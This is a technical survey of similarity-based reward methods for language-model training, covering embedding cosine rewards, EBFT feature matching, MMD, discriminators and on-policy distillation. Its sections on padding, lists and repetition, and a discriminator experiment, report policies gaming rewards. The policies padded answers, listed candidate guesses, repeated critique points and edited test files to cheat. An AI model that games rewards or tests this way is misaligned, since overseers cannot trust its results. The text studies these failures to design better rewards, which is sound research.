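Raising the cosine to a power, as PGSRM does, can remove the incentive to write an output midway between the references. In the example with two answers, committing to one still earns 0.5 on average, while the midway output earns 0.5 with an exponent of 2 and 0.25 with an exponent of 4. Real references for the same prompt are more similar to each other, so a larger exponent is needed. If their cosine is 0.64, the midway output still earns more than committing with an exponent of 4 (0.67 versus 0.58), and it earns less only when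 the exponent is above about 6.4.

Another remedy is to subtract similarity to typical text, as Pappone and colleagues did for exam explanations. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses the same idea to train a model to write consensus statements even when the input contains hidden instructions meant to manipulate it. The reward is calculated by taking the output's cosine similarity to the statement the model would write without the attack, subtracting its cosine similarity to the average embedding of 3,000 ordinary statements, and doubling the result. A separate reward depends on whether the output agrees with the majority.

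If the average embedding lies midway between the two answers in the example, committing to one answer now scores 0.50 − 0.71 = −0.21, which is higher than the midway output's 0.71 − 1 = −0.29. But the subtracted average comes from the whole dataset, so it penalizes text that would fit any prompt and may do little about an answer that is vague only about the question at hand. Using several references per prompt and basing the reward on the closest one would address that directly, if those references are available.

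### Padding, lists and repeated points

The best-documented cases of gaming involve similarity measures other than embeddings. *MaskSearch* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) trained models to fill in missing words in Wikipedia paragraphs by searching for information. One version of the reward was token recall, which does not penalize extra words, and the model learned to pad its answers with irrelevant information.

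They then subtracted a penalty for length:

$$0.2\cdot\min\Big(\max\Big(\log_2\frac{|y|}{8\,|y^\star|},\,0\Big),\,4\Big).$$

The penalty starts when the answer is more than eight times as long as the reference, and it grows by 0.2 with every further doubling, up to 0.8. Answers became much shorter, but the model began listing candidate answers instead. The formula allows this, because if the reference has two tokens, the model can write 16 without penalty, enough for eight two-token guesses.

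Wu and colleagues finally replaced recall with judgments from a 72-billion-parameter language model as the reward. When the same model evaluated the results, the new reward beat plain recall by 35 points and the penalized version by 19. Using one model for both roles probably inflated the margins, but plain recall had clearly failed.

Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, saw similar lists in a model that names the emotions of people in videos. Their reward uses emotion wheels, diagrams that group related emotions, so that "joyful" can match "happy". Synonyms do not lower the score, and every additional word is another chance to match, so the model wrote long strings of emotion words. They tried multiplying the reward by one of three factors whenever the model named more emotions than the reference:

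| Factor, for $m$ words against $n$ in the reference | Value for 6 words against 3 | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| $1/(m-n+1)$ | 0.25 | 67.60 |
| $n/m$ | 0.50 | 67.79 |
| $\log n/\log m$ | 0.61 | 68.05 |
| No factor | 1 | 68.39 |

All three factors stopped the long lists, though the strictest also made the reward deteriorate. The model trained without any factor was gaming the reward with long lists, yet it has the highest score because the evaluation uses the same emotion wheels as the reward.

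In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the policy compares two answers, writes a critique and picks the better one. Part of its reward depends on how well the points in its critique match those in a person's critique, as judged by another language model. When the reward measured recall, the policy wrote far too many points, and its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

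The researchers switched to F1, which also accounts for precision. Longer runs also used a learned model to predict this reward for examples without a human critique. In those runs, the policy started repeating identical points, and the similarity reward rose while the policy picked the better answer less often.

Repetition can raise precision if the matching model counts every copy. A critique with two matching points and two non-matching ones has a precision of 0.5. If it includes each matching point four times, eight of its ten points match and precision rises to 0.8. Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore told the matching model to check for repeated arguments first.

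Before training, recall correctly classified 94% of 49 critiques labeled as sound or unsound, and F1 classified 86%, using the strongest matching model and all of the points. Recall was more accurate on these ordinary outputs but was easier to exploit. The test missed this weakness because it did not include the kind of critique that the policy later learned to write.

### Crediting each step of a reference once

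Repetition can also inflate rewards for partial progress. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that carry out household tasks in a text simulation or shop on a simulated website. Its method, SCPO, takes the longest successful rollout in a group as the reference and gives credit to steps in failed rollouts that resemble steps in the reference. SCPO needs a verifier because the environment must report success, but the same matching could use a stored solution as the reference.

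A cross-encoder, a network that reads two texts together instead of embedding them separately, gives each pair of steps a similarity $M$ between 0 and 1. A failed step earns credit only if $M$ exceeds a threshold and the matching reference step comes after every reference step already credited in that rollout. The credit is

$$\frac{\max(0,\,M-\lambda)}{1-\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that sets the zero point. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and an agent opens the right fridge five times, with a similarity of 0.95 each time. Without the rule, it would collect 0.9 for each opening, or 4.5 in total. With the rule, it gets 0.9 once.

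Because credit only moves forward through the reference, the order in which SCPO considers the failed steps matters. In chronological order, the walking around at the start of nearly every rollout would use up much of the reference, so SCPO uses a different order. A 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 93.7% of the household tasks with the full method, 90.4% with chronological order, and 90.1% when reference steps could earn credit repeatedly.

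Xu and colleagues attribute the last drop to inflated rewards for repetition, but their evidence is indirect. The full method's results varied by about four points over three runs, and three of the six task types went slightly better without the rule. The loss was concentrated in tasks with more steps, where there is more to repeat, but they do not document a policy that learned to repeat itself.

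SCPO brought no clear improvement in preliminary tests on mathematics and code. Opening a fridge twice is easy to recognize as a repeated step, but a correct line of algebra also looks almost the same as one with a wrong sign.

### Observed and predicted gaming of embedding rewards

In the Tibetan study by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, a model trained with an embedding-based reward often mixed in Chinese when nothing checked its script. Adding a script check fixed the problem, but a reward for keeping to a suitable length did not improve the translations and lowered the score on the Chinese reading test by about two points.

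Other safeguards target gaming that researchers expected. *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation* (2026) trains a model to write Thai from Chinese input without any Thai references. Its reward comes from a reranker, a network that search engines use to judge whether a document fits a query. Here the reranker takes the Chinese source and the Thai output together as input. The method rejects outputs that contain Chinese characters or too much Latin script, and it penalizes repetition and unusual length. Even so, the paper warns that the reward may produce wordy or badly formatted text, and it treats this stage as a way to learn meaning before further training.

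Few cases of gaming have been observed with embedding rewards, but this is only weak evidence that these rewards are hard to game. The Tibetan policy trained for a single pass at a very low learning rate, which left little time for it to learn to game the reward. Evaluating with the same kind of similarity as the reward can also hide gaming, as it did with the emotion wheels.

A similarity reward can be highest for an output that is useless for the task. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) trains a model to rewrite sentences so that they become harder to translate but keep their meaning. An early version of the reward kept rising as the rewrite's similarity to the original approached 1, which favored changing almost nothing. The final version gives +0.5 for any similarity of at least 0.70 and −0.5 below that. Once a rewrite passes the threshold, it gets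 no extra reward for copying the original more closely or preserving its meaning more faithfully.

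## Matching the embedding statistics of groups of outputs

A cosine reward scores each rollout on its own, so the policy maximizes its reward by always writing whatever scores highest on average, even if good answers to the prompt vary. Feature matching compares the average embedding of the policy's rollouts with the average embedding of reference text, so a rollout's reward also depends on what else the policy writes for the same prompt. In March 2026, Jelassi and colleagues applied this idea to training language models in a method called energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT).

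### The loss, and why one reference is enough

Write $\phi(y)$ for the embedding of an output $y$ read together with its prompt $x$. Let $\mu_\theta(x)$ be the average of $\phi(y)$ over the policy's outputs for the prompt, and $\mu(x)$ the average over all the reference answers that might come with it. The feature-matching loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\|\mu_\theta(x)-\mu(x)\|^2\,\big].$$

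It is zero when the two averages agree for every prompt.

A dataset usually has one reference per prompt, so nobody can compute $\mu(x)$. EBFT puts the embedding of the single reference $y^\star$ in its place. For a given prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y^\star}\|\mu_\theta-\phi(y^\star)\|^2=\|\mu_\theta-\mu\|^2+\mathbb{E}_{y^\star}\|\phi(y^\star)-\mu\|^2.$$

The last term is the variance of the reference embeddings. It doesn't depend on the policy, so it has no gradient, and training on the loss with one reference therefore moves the parameters in the right direction on average. The update from each reference is noisy, but the noise averages out over many prompts. This argument assumes fresh references. With repeated passes over a small dataset, a policy can also lower the loss by memorizing the stored answers, as in SFT.

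Because of the variance term, even a perfect policy has a measured loss above zero. Jelassi and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that this minimum cannot fall as the outputs get longer. They find that an SFT model's loss rises with length, but only part of that rise is evidence that the model drifts.

### Alignment minus resemblance

Differentiating the loss gives an ordinary policy gradient. With $n$ rollouts for a prompt, the reward of rollout $y_j$ is

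$$r_j = 2\,\phi(y_j)\cdot\phi(y^\star)\;-\;\frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{i\neq j}\phi(y_j)\cdot\phi(y_i).$$

The alignment term rewards a rollout's similarity to the reference, and the diversity term subtracts its average similarity to the other rollouts. If all embeddings have length 1, the alignment term alone is a cosine reward.

Suppose a prompt has two good answers, A and B, with embeddings at right angles. The reference is A in 60% of cases and B in 40%, and the policy writes A with probability $q$. The average cosine reward is $0.6q+0.4(1-q)$, which is highest at $q=1$, so training pushes all the probability to A. The feature-matching loss is $2(q-0.6)^2$, which is lowest at $q=0.6$. The expected rewards are:

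| Probability of A | Cosine reward, A | Cosine reward, B | Feature-matching reward, A | Feature-matching reward, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 | +0.6 |

A vague answer halfway between A and B can beat both under a cosine reward, but it loses that advantage here too. The average of the reference embeddings has length 0.72. A policy that always writes the same text has an average embedding of length 1, so it cannot match the reference average, and its loss is at least 0.08. The 60/40 mixture has zero loss.

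### One training iteration

In the coding experiments, EBFT takes a text of up to 1,024 tokens and cuts it every eight tokens. At each cut, the preceding tokens form a prompt and the next eight tokens are its reference, so a full-length text yields 127 pairs. The policy samples four eight-token continuations for each prompt. It generates the continuations for all prompts in parallel, using an attention mask that lets each new token depend only on its own prompt and continuation.

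EBFT then runs each prompt followed by its continuation through a frozen copy of the starting model. It takes the last token's activations from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network, scales each vector to length 1, and joins them into one embedding. Jelassi and colleagues chose these depths on the intuition that early layers mostly hold surface information and the final layers specialize in predicting the next token.

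The baseline for each rollout is the average reward of the other three. EBFT recomputes those rewards without the other rollouts' similarity to the one being scored, because including it would bias the gradient. The update may also include ordinary SFT loss, with a weight $\gamma$ of up to 0.1.

EBFT gives all eight tokens of a continuation the same credit, but it assigns a new score every eight tokens, so the signal is much denser than one score for a whole program. However, every rollout starts from reference text, and the policy never trains on more than eight tokens of its own output at a time (four in the translation experiments). This limits how directly EBFT can correct exposure bias.

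### Whitening with four rollouts

The numbers in an embedding are often correlated, and a few directions can dominate every comparison. Whitening rescales the embedding space so that these directions no longer dominate. EBFT estimates the matrix $\hat\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_j\phi(y_j)\phi(y_j)^\top$ from the rollouts for a prompt and multiplies every embedding by the square root of the pseudoinverse of $\hat\Sigma$. If the exact matrix is used instead of the estimate, the whitened loss approximates the $\chi^2$ divergence between the policy and the data. When the two distributions are close, this divergence is about twice the KL divergence that SFT minimizes.

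With four rollouts and thousands of dimensions, the estimate is very inaccurate. Jelassi and colleagues show that whitening then makes any two different rollouts exactly orthogonal, however similar they were before. The diversity term in these experiments therefore penalizes only verbatim repeats. It is zero for a rollout that occurs once, 1.33 for one that occurs twice, and 2 if all four are identical.

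The alignment term also changes, and depends on the weighted sum of the four rollout embeddings that best reproduces the reference's embedding. If the rollouts are all different and the best weights are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, the alignment terms are 1.67, 1.00, 0.33 and −0.33. Weights a tenth as large give the same four numbers, because EBFT scales the whitened vectors to length 1. It scales them because the alignment term would otherwise be tiny and the diversity term would dominate. As a result, the update is just as large when none of the rollouts is anything like the reference, a weakness that GRPO shares.

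In the example with answers A and B, the whitened reward still balances close to 60/40 if each answer always has the same wording. If each comes in many wordings, rollouts seldom repeat and the penalty disappears. Paraphrases in the same group then share the alignment credit, which keeps the policy from dropping B entirely. However, a rough calculation puts the balance nearer 80/20. Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge that the whitened reward does not exactly minimize any particular loss.

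### Why "energy-based"

The name comes from a variant of the objective that adds a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$. The best policy for that variant has the form

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{-E(x,y)},\qquad E(x,y)=\chi_x\cdot\phi(y).$$

$E$ is an energy and, as in physics, outputs with lower energy are more probable. Lowering an output's energy by 0.69 doubles its probability relative to the others. Among vectors up to a set length, $\chi_x$ makes the reference answers most likely. Feature matching with the penalty therefore fits an energy-based model without computing $\chi_x$. The experiments left the penalty out, so this explains the motivation for EBFT better than the results.

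### Results on code

Jelassi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100,000 programming questions with reference solutions. They compared EBFT with SFT and with RLVR, whose reward was 1 if a program passed all its unit tests. Each method made two passes over the data, and in the warm-started versions the first pass was SFT. In the table, pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 sampled programs is correct. The accuracies are averages over HumanEval, MBPP (another set of short Python problems) and a version of HumanEval in eight other programming languages.

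| Training | Greedy | pass@1 | pass@16 | Cross-entropy | Feature loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 42.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| SFT | 48.3% | 45.5% | 72.8% | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| EBFT | 54.8% | 51.0% | 77.1% | 0.207 | 0.258 |
| EBFT, warm-started | 53.4% | 50.8% | 75.6% | 0.190 | 0.255 |
| RLVR | 53.5% | 51.0% | 75.2% | 0.774 | 0.442 |
| RLVR, warm-started | 52.4% | 52.9% | 74.9% | 0.389 | 0.402 |

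EBFT matched RLVR without running any tests during training. This is better evidence than most similarity rewards have, because the benchmarks run the programs and don't use the embeddings that EBFT trains on. Warm-started RLVR had the best pass@1, at 52.9% against 51.0% for EBFT, and plain RLVR was slightly ahead on the eight other programming languages by every measure. The figures are the best result for each method, and Jelassi and colleagues tried nine combinations of EBFT's two main weights but only two batch sizes for RLVR, which gave EBFT more chances of a good run. Differences of one or two points in either direction probably mean little.

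The gap to SFT is larger, and EBFT even ended with a lower cross-entropy on held-out answers, although cross-entropy is exactly what SFT minimizes. Jelassi and colleagues credit whitening, because of its connection to the KL divergence. Part of the difference comes from the SFT loss mixed into EBFT, but cross-entropy still fell to about 0.25 without it. (The paper's main and appendix tables give different cross-entropies for the same methods, but EBFT beats SFT in both.)

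Another possible reason is the number of updates. EBFT used batches of 16 texts and SFT used 64 or 128, so EBFT probably updated the model at least four times as often in each pass. In Chang and colleagues' BLEU experiments, the same kind of difference determined whether SFT came out ahead. But more SFT might not have helped here, because when SFT trained on the questions as well as the answers, accuracy rose quickly and then fell.

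RLVR cannot train on raw Python code because it has no tests. A model trained on this code with EBFT had a pass@1 of 52.4% on the two Python benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, compared with 46.7% with SFT and 41.9% before training. With greedy decoding, EBFT raised HumanEval from 34.8% to 50.0% and MBPP from 59.9% to 61.1%, while SFT raised HumanEval to 45.1% but lowered MBPP to 55.6%. SFT's learning rate was at least five times EBFT's, so forgetting may explain some of SFT's drop on MBPP.

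In the raw-code result, EBFT wrote clearly better programs than SFT. Oddly, the two methods finished with nearly the same feature loss (0.320 for EBFT and 0.321 for SFT) and cross-entropy (0.499 and 0.501), which are the quantities the theory is about.

### Results on translation

For translation, Jelassi and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on 100,000 sentence pairs and used BLEU as the RLVR reward. They evaluated with COMET, a network that people's ratings of translations have taught to score new ones. These are the scores with greedy decoding:

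| Training | News and general text | Reddit comments | Film subtitles | Feature loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.649 | 0.627 | 0.658 | 0.637 |
| SFT | 0.747 | 0.703 | 0.701 | 0.690 |
| EBFT | 0.740 | 0.737 | 0.700 | 0.578 |
| EBFT, warm-started | 0.753 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.580 |
| RLVR | 0.704 | 0.705 | 0.684 | 0.641 |
| RLVR, warm-started | 0.738 | 0.727 | 0.708 | 0.718 |

Plain EBFT beat SFT on the Reddit comments, which are full of slang and typing errors, but SFT matched or slightly beat it on the other two test sets. Warm-started RLVR had the best average BLEU with greedy decoding, as expected, since it was trained on BLEU.

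The feature loss is again a poor guide to which model translates or programs better. SFT made the translations much better but raised the feature loss, and warm-started RLVR has the highest loss in the table but better average translations than SFT. On code, too, RLVR raised the loss well above its starting value while matching EBFT's pass@1. A lower loss may still be worth having if the aim is for outputs to vary the way human text does.

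The sample outputs suggest that much of EBFT's advantage is tidiness. RLVR models often appended translations into other languages or called a helper function without defining it. One example that the paper labels clean, though, translates "What a way for spring training to end" into French that begins "Quel bonheur" ("what happiness"), although the source sentence doesn't express happiness.

### What the ablations say about the features

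Jelassi and colleagues varied the design on the programming questions, with the SFT loss switched off. Performance fell most when they omitted whitening or averaged the activations over all tokens instead of taking them at the last one. Replacing the frozen model's weights with random ones reduced performance only modestly. Using a 7-billion-parameter frozen model instead of the 1.5-billion-parameter copy gave similar results.

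The result with random weights is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the signal as semantic. A random network has learned nothing about Python, but its activations still depend on the tokens it reads, so continuations that share tokens with the reference will tend to have embeddings near the reference's. Comparing these embeddings is closer to a soft measure of word overlap than to a comparison of meanings. Over eight tokens the two may hardly differ, because a continuation that means the same as the reference will usually share much of its wording. One could test this by keeping the short rollouts and the penalty for repeats but scoring alignment with plain token overlap. If that worked nearly as well, most of EBFT's benefit would come from where and how often it scores the policy, and little from the embeddings.

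Whitening may also explain why the larger network did not help. With four rollouts, the reward uses only the part of the reference's embedding that some combination of the rollouts' embeddings can reproduce, so anything else a larger network represents about the reference does not affect the reward. These experiments cover one task with short rollouts, and trained features could still matter much more for a paragraph of an essay, where two good continuations may share few words.

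The penalty for repeats seems to matter. When Jelassi and colleagues halved or removed it without using an SFT loss, cross-entropy rose during training and accuracy was slightly worse. With an SFT weight of 0.1, cross-entropy fell about equally fast whatever the size of the penalty, so the SFT loss can stabilize training in the same way.

### Can a policy fool the loss?

Jelassi and colleagues state that feature matching "cannot be fooled" by a model that matches some statistics and diverges elsewhere. This is true only if the embedding is rich enough that two different distributions never have the same average embedding. They hypothesize that their embeddings come close to meeting this condition, but they do not test it.

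Without the condition, a policy can achieve a perfect loss and never write a reference answer. Suppose four texts have embeddings that point north, south, east and west. If half the references are the east text and half are the west text, their average embedding is zero. A policy that writes only the north and south texts, equally often, also has an average embedding of zero, so its loss is perfect.

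No embedding of fixed size can rule this out for every distribution. By Radon's theorem, any $d+2$ points in $d$ dimensions can be split into two groups such that some weighted average of one group equals some weighted average of the other. EBFT's embeddings have a few thousand dimensions, and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than $10^{41}$ continuations of eight tokens, so some pairs of distributions have no text in common but exactly the same average embedding.

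That is less of a concern because after most lines of code only a few continuations are plausible, and a policy that starts from a decent model mostly stays among them. The condition requires only that the embeddings of the plausible texts be sufficiently independent of each other, regardless of what the texts mean. Random features can satisfy it as well as trained ones, so the theorem cannot explain why one embedding makes a better reward than another. It also doesn't cover the whitened reward used in the experiments. The practical evidence is stronger than the theoretical argument, because accuracy on independent tests rose after two passes at a low learning rate, though these runs don't show what much longer training would do.

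### Cost and untested ground

One pass of SFT over the programming questions took half an hour on one GPU. One pass of EBFT took about 36 hours with code that Jelassi and colleagues describe as under-optimized, compared with 28 hours for RLVR on two GPUs. They recommend EBFT as a last stage after SFT.

The experiments covered models of up to 7 billion parameters. HumanEval accuracy rose from 35% to 49% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 37% to 60% at 3 billion, and from 55% to 69% at 7 billion, so the gain was as large at 7 billion as at 1.5 billion. *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026), a summary for a wider audience, describes the method as working on any text data. The method does need only text, but the text must be worth matching. The experiments cover code and translation, which both have fairly constrained answers, and used rollouts of at most eight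 tokens. There is no evidence yet for essays or advice.

### Kernels and maximum mean discrepancy

Comparing averages is the simplest case of a more general measure, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It replaces the product of two embeddings with a similarity function $k$, called a kernel:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y^\star,y^{\star\prime})]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,y^\star)],$$

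where $y$ and $y'$ are independent rollouts and $y^\star$ and $y^{\star\prime}$ independent references. With the plain product as kernel, this is the feature-matching loss. With the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\|a-b\|^2/2\sigma^2}$, it is zero only if the two distributions of embeddings are identical. In the compass example, where matching averages gave a perfect score to a policy that was entirely wrong, a Gaussian kernel with $\sigma=1$ gives 0.40.

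*Representation-Space MMD for Diffusion Language Models* (Drobyshevskiy, Sudakov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kernels for training diffusion language models to write well in fewer steps. These models start from a masked or noisy text and refine many positions at once. On grade-school math, applying the Gaussian kernel to the embeddings of individual tokens gave the best accuracy for a given amount of computation. Matching averages gave lower accuracy, and the gap was larger in models that work on tokens than in models that work on continuous vectors. Removing the term that keeps rollouts apart also lowered accuracy and made the continuous models collapse quickly.

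The method also worked on a coding model with 16 billion parameters. After 19 minutes of training on eight GPUs, the model improved from 83.5% to 85.9% on one benchmark and from 79.2% to 83.0% on another, while generating more tokens per step. However, Drobyshevskiy and colleagues say that matching the distribution of token embeddings has not been shown to determine the distribution of whole texts.

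MMD is easiest to understand when there are only a few possible outputs. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, trained a model to draw at random from a distribution described in the prompt. The untrained model is bad at this. Asked to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 68%. If the target probability of an outcome is $p^\star$, and $\hat p_{-j}$ is the share of the other rollouts with the same outcome as rollout $j$, the reward is

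$$A_j = 2\,(p^\star-\hat p_{-j}).$$

This is the EBFT reward with each outcome given its own embedding dimension and the known probability used in place of a sampled reference. If the target is 60% A and 40% B, and nine of ten rollouts give A, each A gets a reward of −0.58 and the single B gets +0.80.

Training took about one GPU-hour and lowered the probability of heads to 4%. On types of distribution absent from training, the median error, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.59 to 0.38. SFT on the exact target probabilities reduced this error to 0.41, but it also lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test by 23 points, while the MMD reward did not lower that score.

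Arabi and colleagues also explain why each rollout needs its own score. If every rollout in a group gets the same score, based on how well the group matches the target, GRPO subtracts the group's mean and every rollout's advantage is zero. Comparing groups with each other restores a signal, but in their experiments this did not reduce the error on the main training distributions. Drobyshevskiy and colleagues compare groups successfully. One difference is that their group score is an unbiased estimate of MMD up to a constant, while Arabi and colleagues used a distance that is biased in small samples.

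The choice of baseline matters for small groups. Subtracting GRPO's ordinary group mean slightly favors outputs that are already common, so the formula from Arabi and colleagues implies that training with groups of four rollouts would settle at 65/35 in the 60/40 example. The effect is negligible at the group size of 64 that they use. EBFT corrects the baseline to avoid this effect.

Distances other than MMD can also supply such a reward. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri et al., 2026) compared four distances, including MMD, while training a model to use five categories of answer, such as five languages for math solutions, in set proportions. The squared difference, which is equivalent to MMD here, rewards a category in proportion to $p^\star-\hat p$, where $p^\star$ is the category's target share and $\hat p$ is its current share. The forward KL divergence gives a reward of $p^\star/\hat p-1$.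 For answer B at a target of 0.4 and a current share of 0.1, that is 0.3 against 3, so the KL reward pushes the model much harder toward rare categories. When the target proportions were unequal, models trained with rewards based on KL and related divergences came closer to them than models trained with the squared difference.

Both studies need a finite list of outcomes and known target proportions. Arabi and colleagues leave to future work the extension to free-form text, where example responses would serve as the target. EBFT already does a version of this, with the plain product as its kernel.

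### Learned discriminators

Another way to compare rollouts with references is to train a discriminator, a network that predicts whether a text is a reference or a rollout. The policy's reward for a rollout is the discriminator's predicted probability that the rollout is a reference, and training alternates between the two networks. The discriminator is a kind of learned reward model, but it learns from reference text instead of ratings.

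Feature matching is equivalent to using a discriminator that can only take a weighted sum of frozen features. Such a discriminator separates the averages by $w\cdot(\mu_\theta-\mu)$, and the largest value this can take over unit vectors $w$ is exactly $\|\mu_\theta-\mu\|$. The best weights have a formula, so there is no second network whose training could become unstable. But the frozen features cannot adapt if the policy's outputs differ from the target outputs in a way the features do not capture.

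*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) makes that last point against EBFT, and one of its experiments shows an example of adaptation. The models solved number puzzles and could cheat by editing the test file. The reward was the test result multiplied by the discriminator's probability. Cheating began to spread around step 30 and then fell to almost nothing, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognize it. Cheating took over when the test result was the only reward.

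However, the accuracy gain in bug fixing depended on the tests. Training with both the tests and the discriminator raised accuracy from 50% to 65%. Training with the discriminator alone taught the model to make small edits like a human programmer's, but no more of its fixes were correct. EBFT improved accuracy on code without tests, but on a different task and starting from base models, so the two results do not show which approach is better.

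Two papers do without a verifier. In *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai and Provilkov, 2025), a single model learns both to write answers and to distinguish its own answers from an expert's. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), the only reward is a judge's probability that an answer is the reference.

A discriminator can also learn to rely on an unhelpful feature. When Damani and colleagues gave theirs whole stories to compare, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories oscillated as the two networks adapted to each other. Training became steadier when the discriminator saw only short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone, written by another language model. That amounts to choosing the features by hand, which a learned discriminator was supposed to make unnecessary.

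## Token probabilities from a second model

A trained language model already assigns a probability to every token, so it can score the policy's text without first learning from reference text, as a discriminator must. In on-policy distillation, the policy (the student) writes an answer, and a separate model (the teacher) computes the probability of each token given the prompt and the preceding tokens. Training raises the student's probability for tokens that the teacher rated more likely than the student did, and lowers it for the rest. The method needs prompts and a teacher, but no reference answers.

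### From reverse KL to a score for every token

The aim is to lower the reverse KL divergence between the student $\pi_\theta$ and the teacher $\pi_T$. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the divergence is a sum over tokens:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t A_t\Big],\qquad A_t=\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

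Lowering the divergence therefore means maximizing a reward equal to the sum of the $A_t$. Part of this reward depends on the student's parameters, so the product rule adds a second term to the gradient, as it did when the reward was the probability of a reference answer. Here that term is the average of $-\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over the student's own samples, which is zero, so it can be left out. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *OPD+* that leaving out the second term biases the gradient for divergences in general.

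The exact gradient weights token $t$ by the sum of $A_t$ and all later terms, because the choice of a token affects everything after it. Most implementations keep only $A_t$. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this biases the gradient but makes it much less noisy. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the paper's worst-case bound on the variance grows with $T^2$ instead of $T^4$. Thinking Machines Lab's blog post *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) reports that including later terms did not improve results.

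Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the student writes "The capital is Sydney, on the coast". With invented probabilities, the advantages are:

| Token | Student | Teacher | Advantage $A_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.18 |
| capital | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| Sydney | 0.50 | 0.01 | −3.91 |
| , | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| on | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.41 |
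| the | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| coast | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.29 |

The teacher penalizes the wrong word, "Sydney", which is much more precise than giving the whole sentence one score. But it scores each token given the text before it, so the rest of the false sentence earns a small reward because Sydney is on the coast. In a real example from the Thinking Machines post, the student treated a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalized the phrases that started the wrong approach but not the wrong final answer, because the answer was predictable by then.

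The advantages are also zero when the student and teacher agree, and small differences stay small because the scores aren't normalized. GRPO's normalization magnifies such differences. One rollout per prompt is enough, and it can be incomplete.

The update directly raises the probability of "Canberra" only when the student samples it. If the student gives that word a probability of 0.20 and the teacher gives it 0.95, one rollout in five will contain it and receive +1.56. If the student's probability is 0.001, training mostly lowers the probability of "Sydney", and other wrong cities can take its place. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) simulated such a case in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*. The student's initially most likely token gradually disappeared, while the teacher's most likely token stayed near zero.

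Some versions compare the two models' probabilities for several candidate tokens at each position, or for the whole vocabulary. Li, Zuo and colleagues (*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, 2026) found that, in one setting, using only the sampled token worked about as well as using the student's 4, 16 or 64 most likely tokens.

### When the vocabularies differ

The teacher has to assign a probability to the exact token the student wrote. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, therefore list a shared vocabulary as a requirement. If the two models split text differently, the teacher may give a low probability to a piece of a word even when it would have been likely to write the same word split into other pieces.

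Formatting tokens cause the same problem. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, distillation raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on five math benchmarks from 28.2 to 36.4. Leaving the problematic special tokens out of the loss raised it to 40.7. Their method, which compares the models over the teacher's most probable tokens, reached 41.7 without leaving those tokens out. Excluding the tokens therefore improved distillation by 4.3 points, compared with 5.3 for their method.

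A more general solution is to align the two tokenizations by character. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) divide the log-probability of each of the scoring model's tokens among the student's tokens in proportion to the characters they share. For example, the student might split "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", while the scoring model splits it into "unhappi" and "ness", with log-probabilities of −3.5 and −0.1. Two of the seven characters in "unhappi" belong to "un", so "un" gets two-sevenths of −3.5, which is −1.0. "happiness" gets the remaining −2.5 plus the −0.1 from "ness", which is −2.6. The total is still −3.6, though the division within the word is arbitrary. Scoring only whole answers avoids the problem but loses the token-level detail.

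### What distillation has achieved

Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with SFT on 400,000 prompts, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024, a math competition. On-policy distillation then raised its score to 70% in about 150 steps. The Qwen team had reported 67.6% for reinforcement learning and 74.4% for distillation, which took about a tenth as much computing time.

The lab also ran an experiment closer to the tasks that lack a verifier. SFT on internal company documents, mixed with chat data, taught Qwen3-8B facts about the company but lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 85% to 79%. The lab then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on ordinary chat prompts. The instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and accuracy on questions about the company rose from 36% to 41%.

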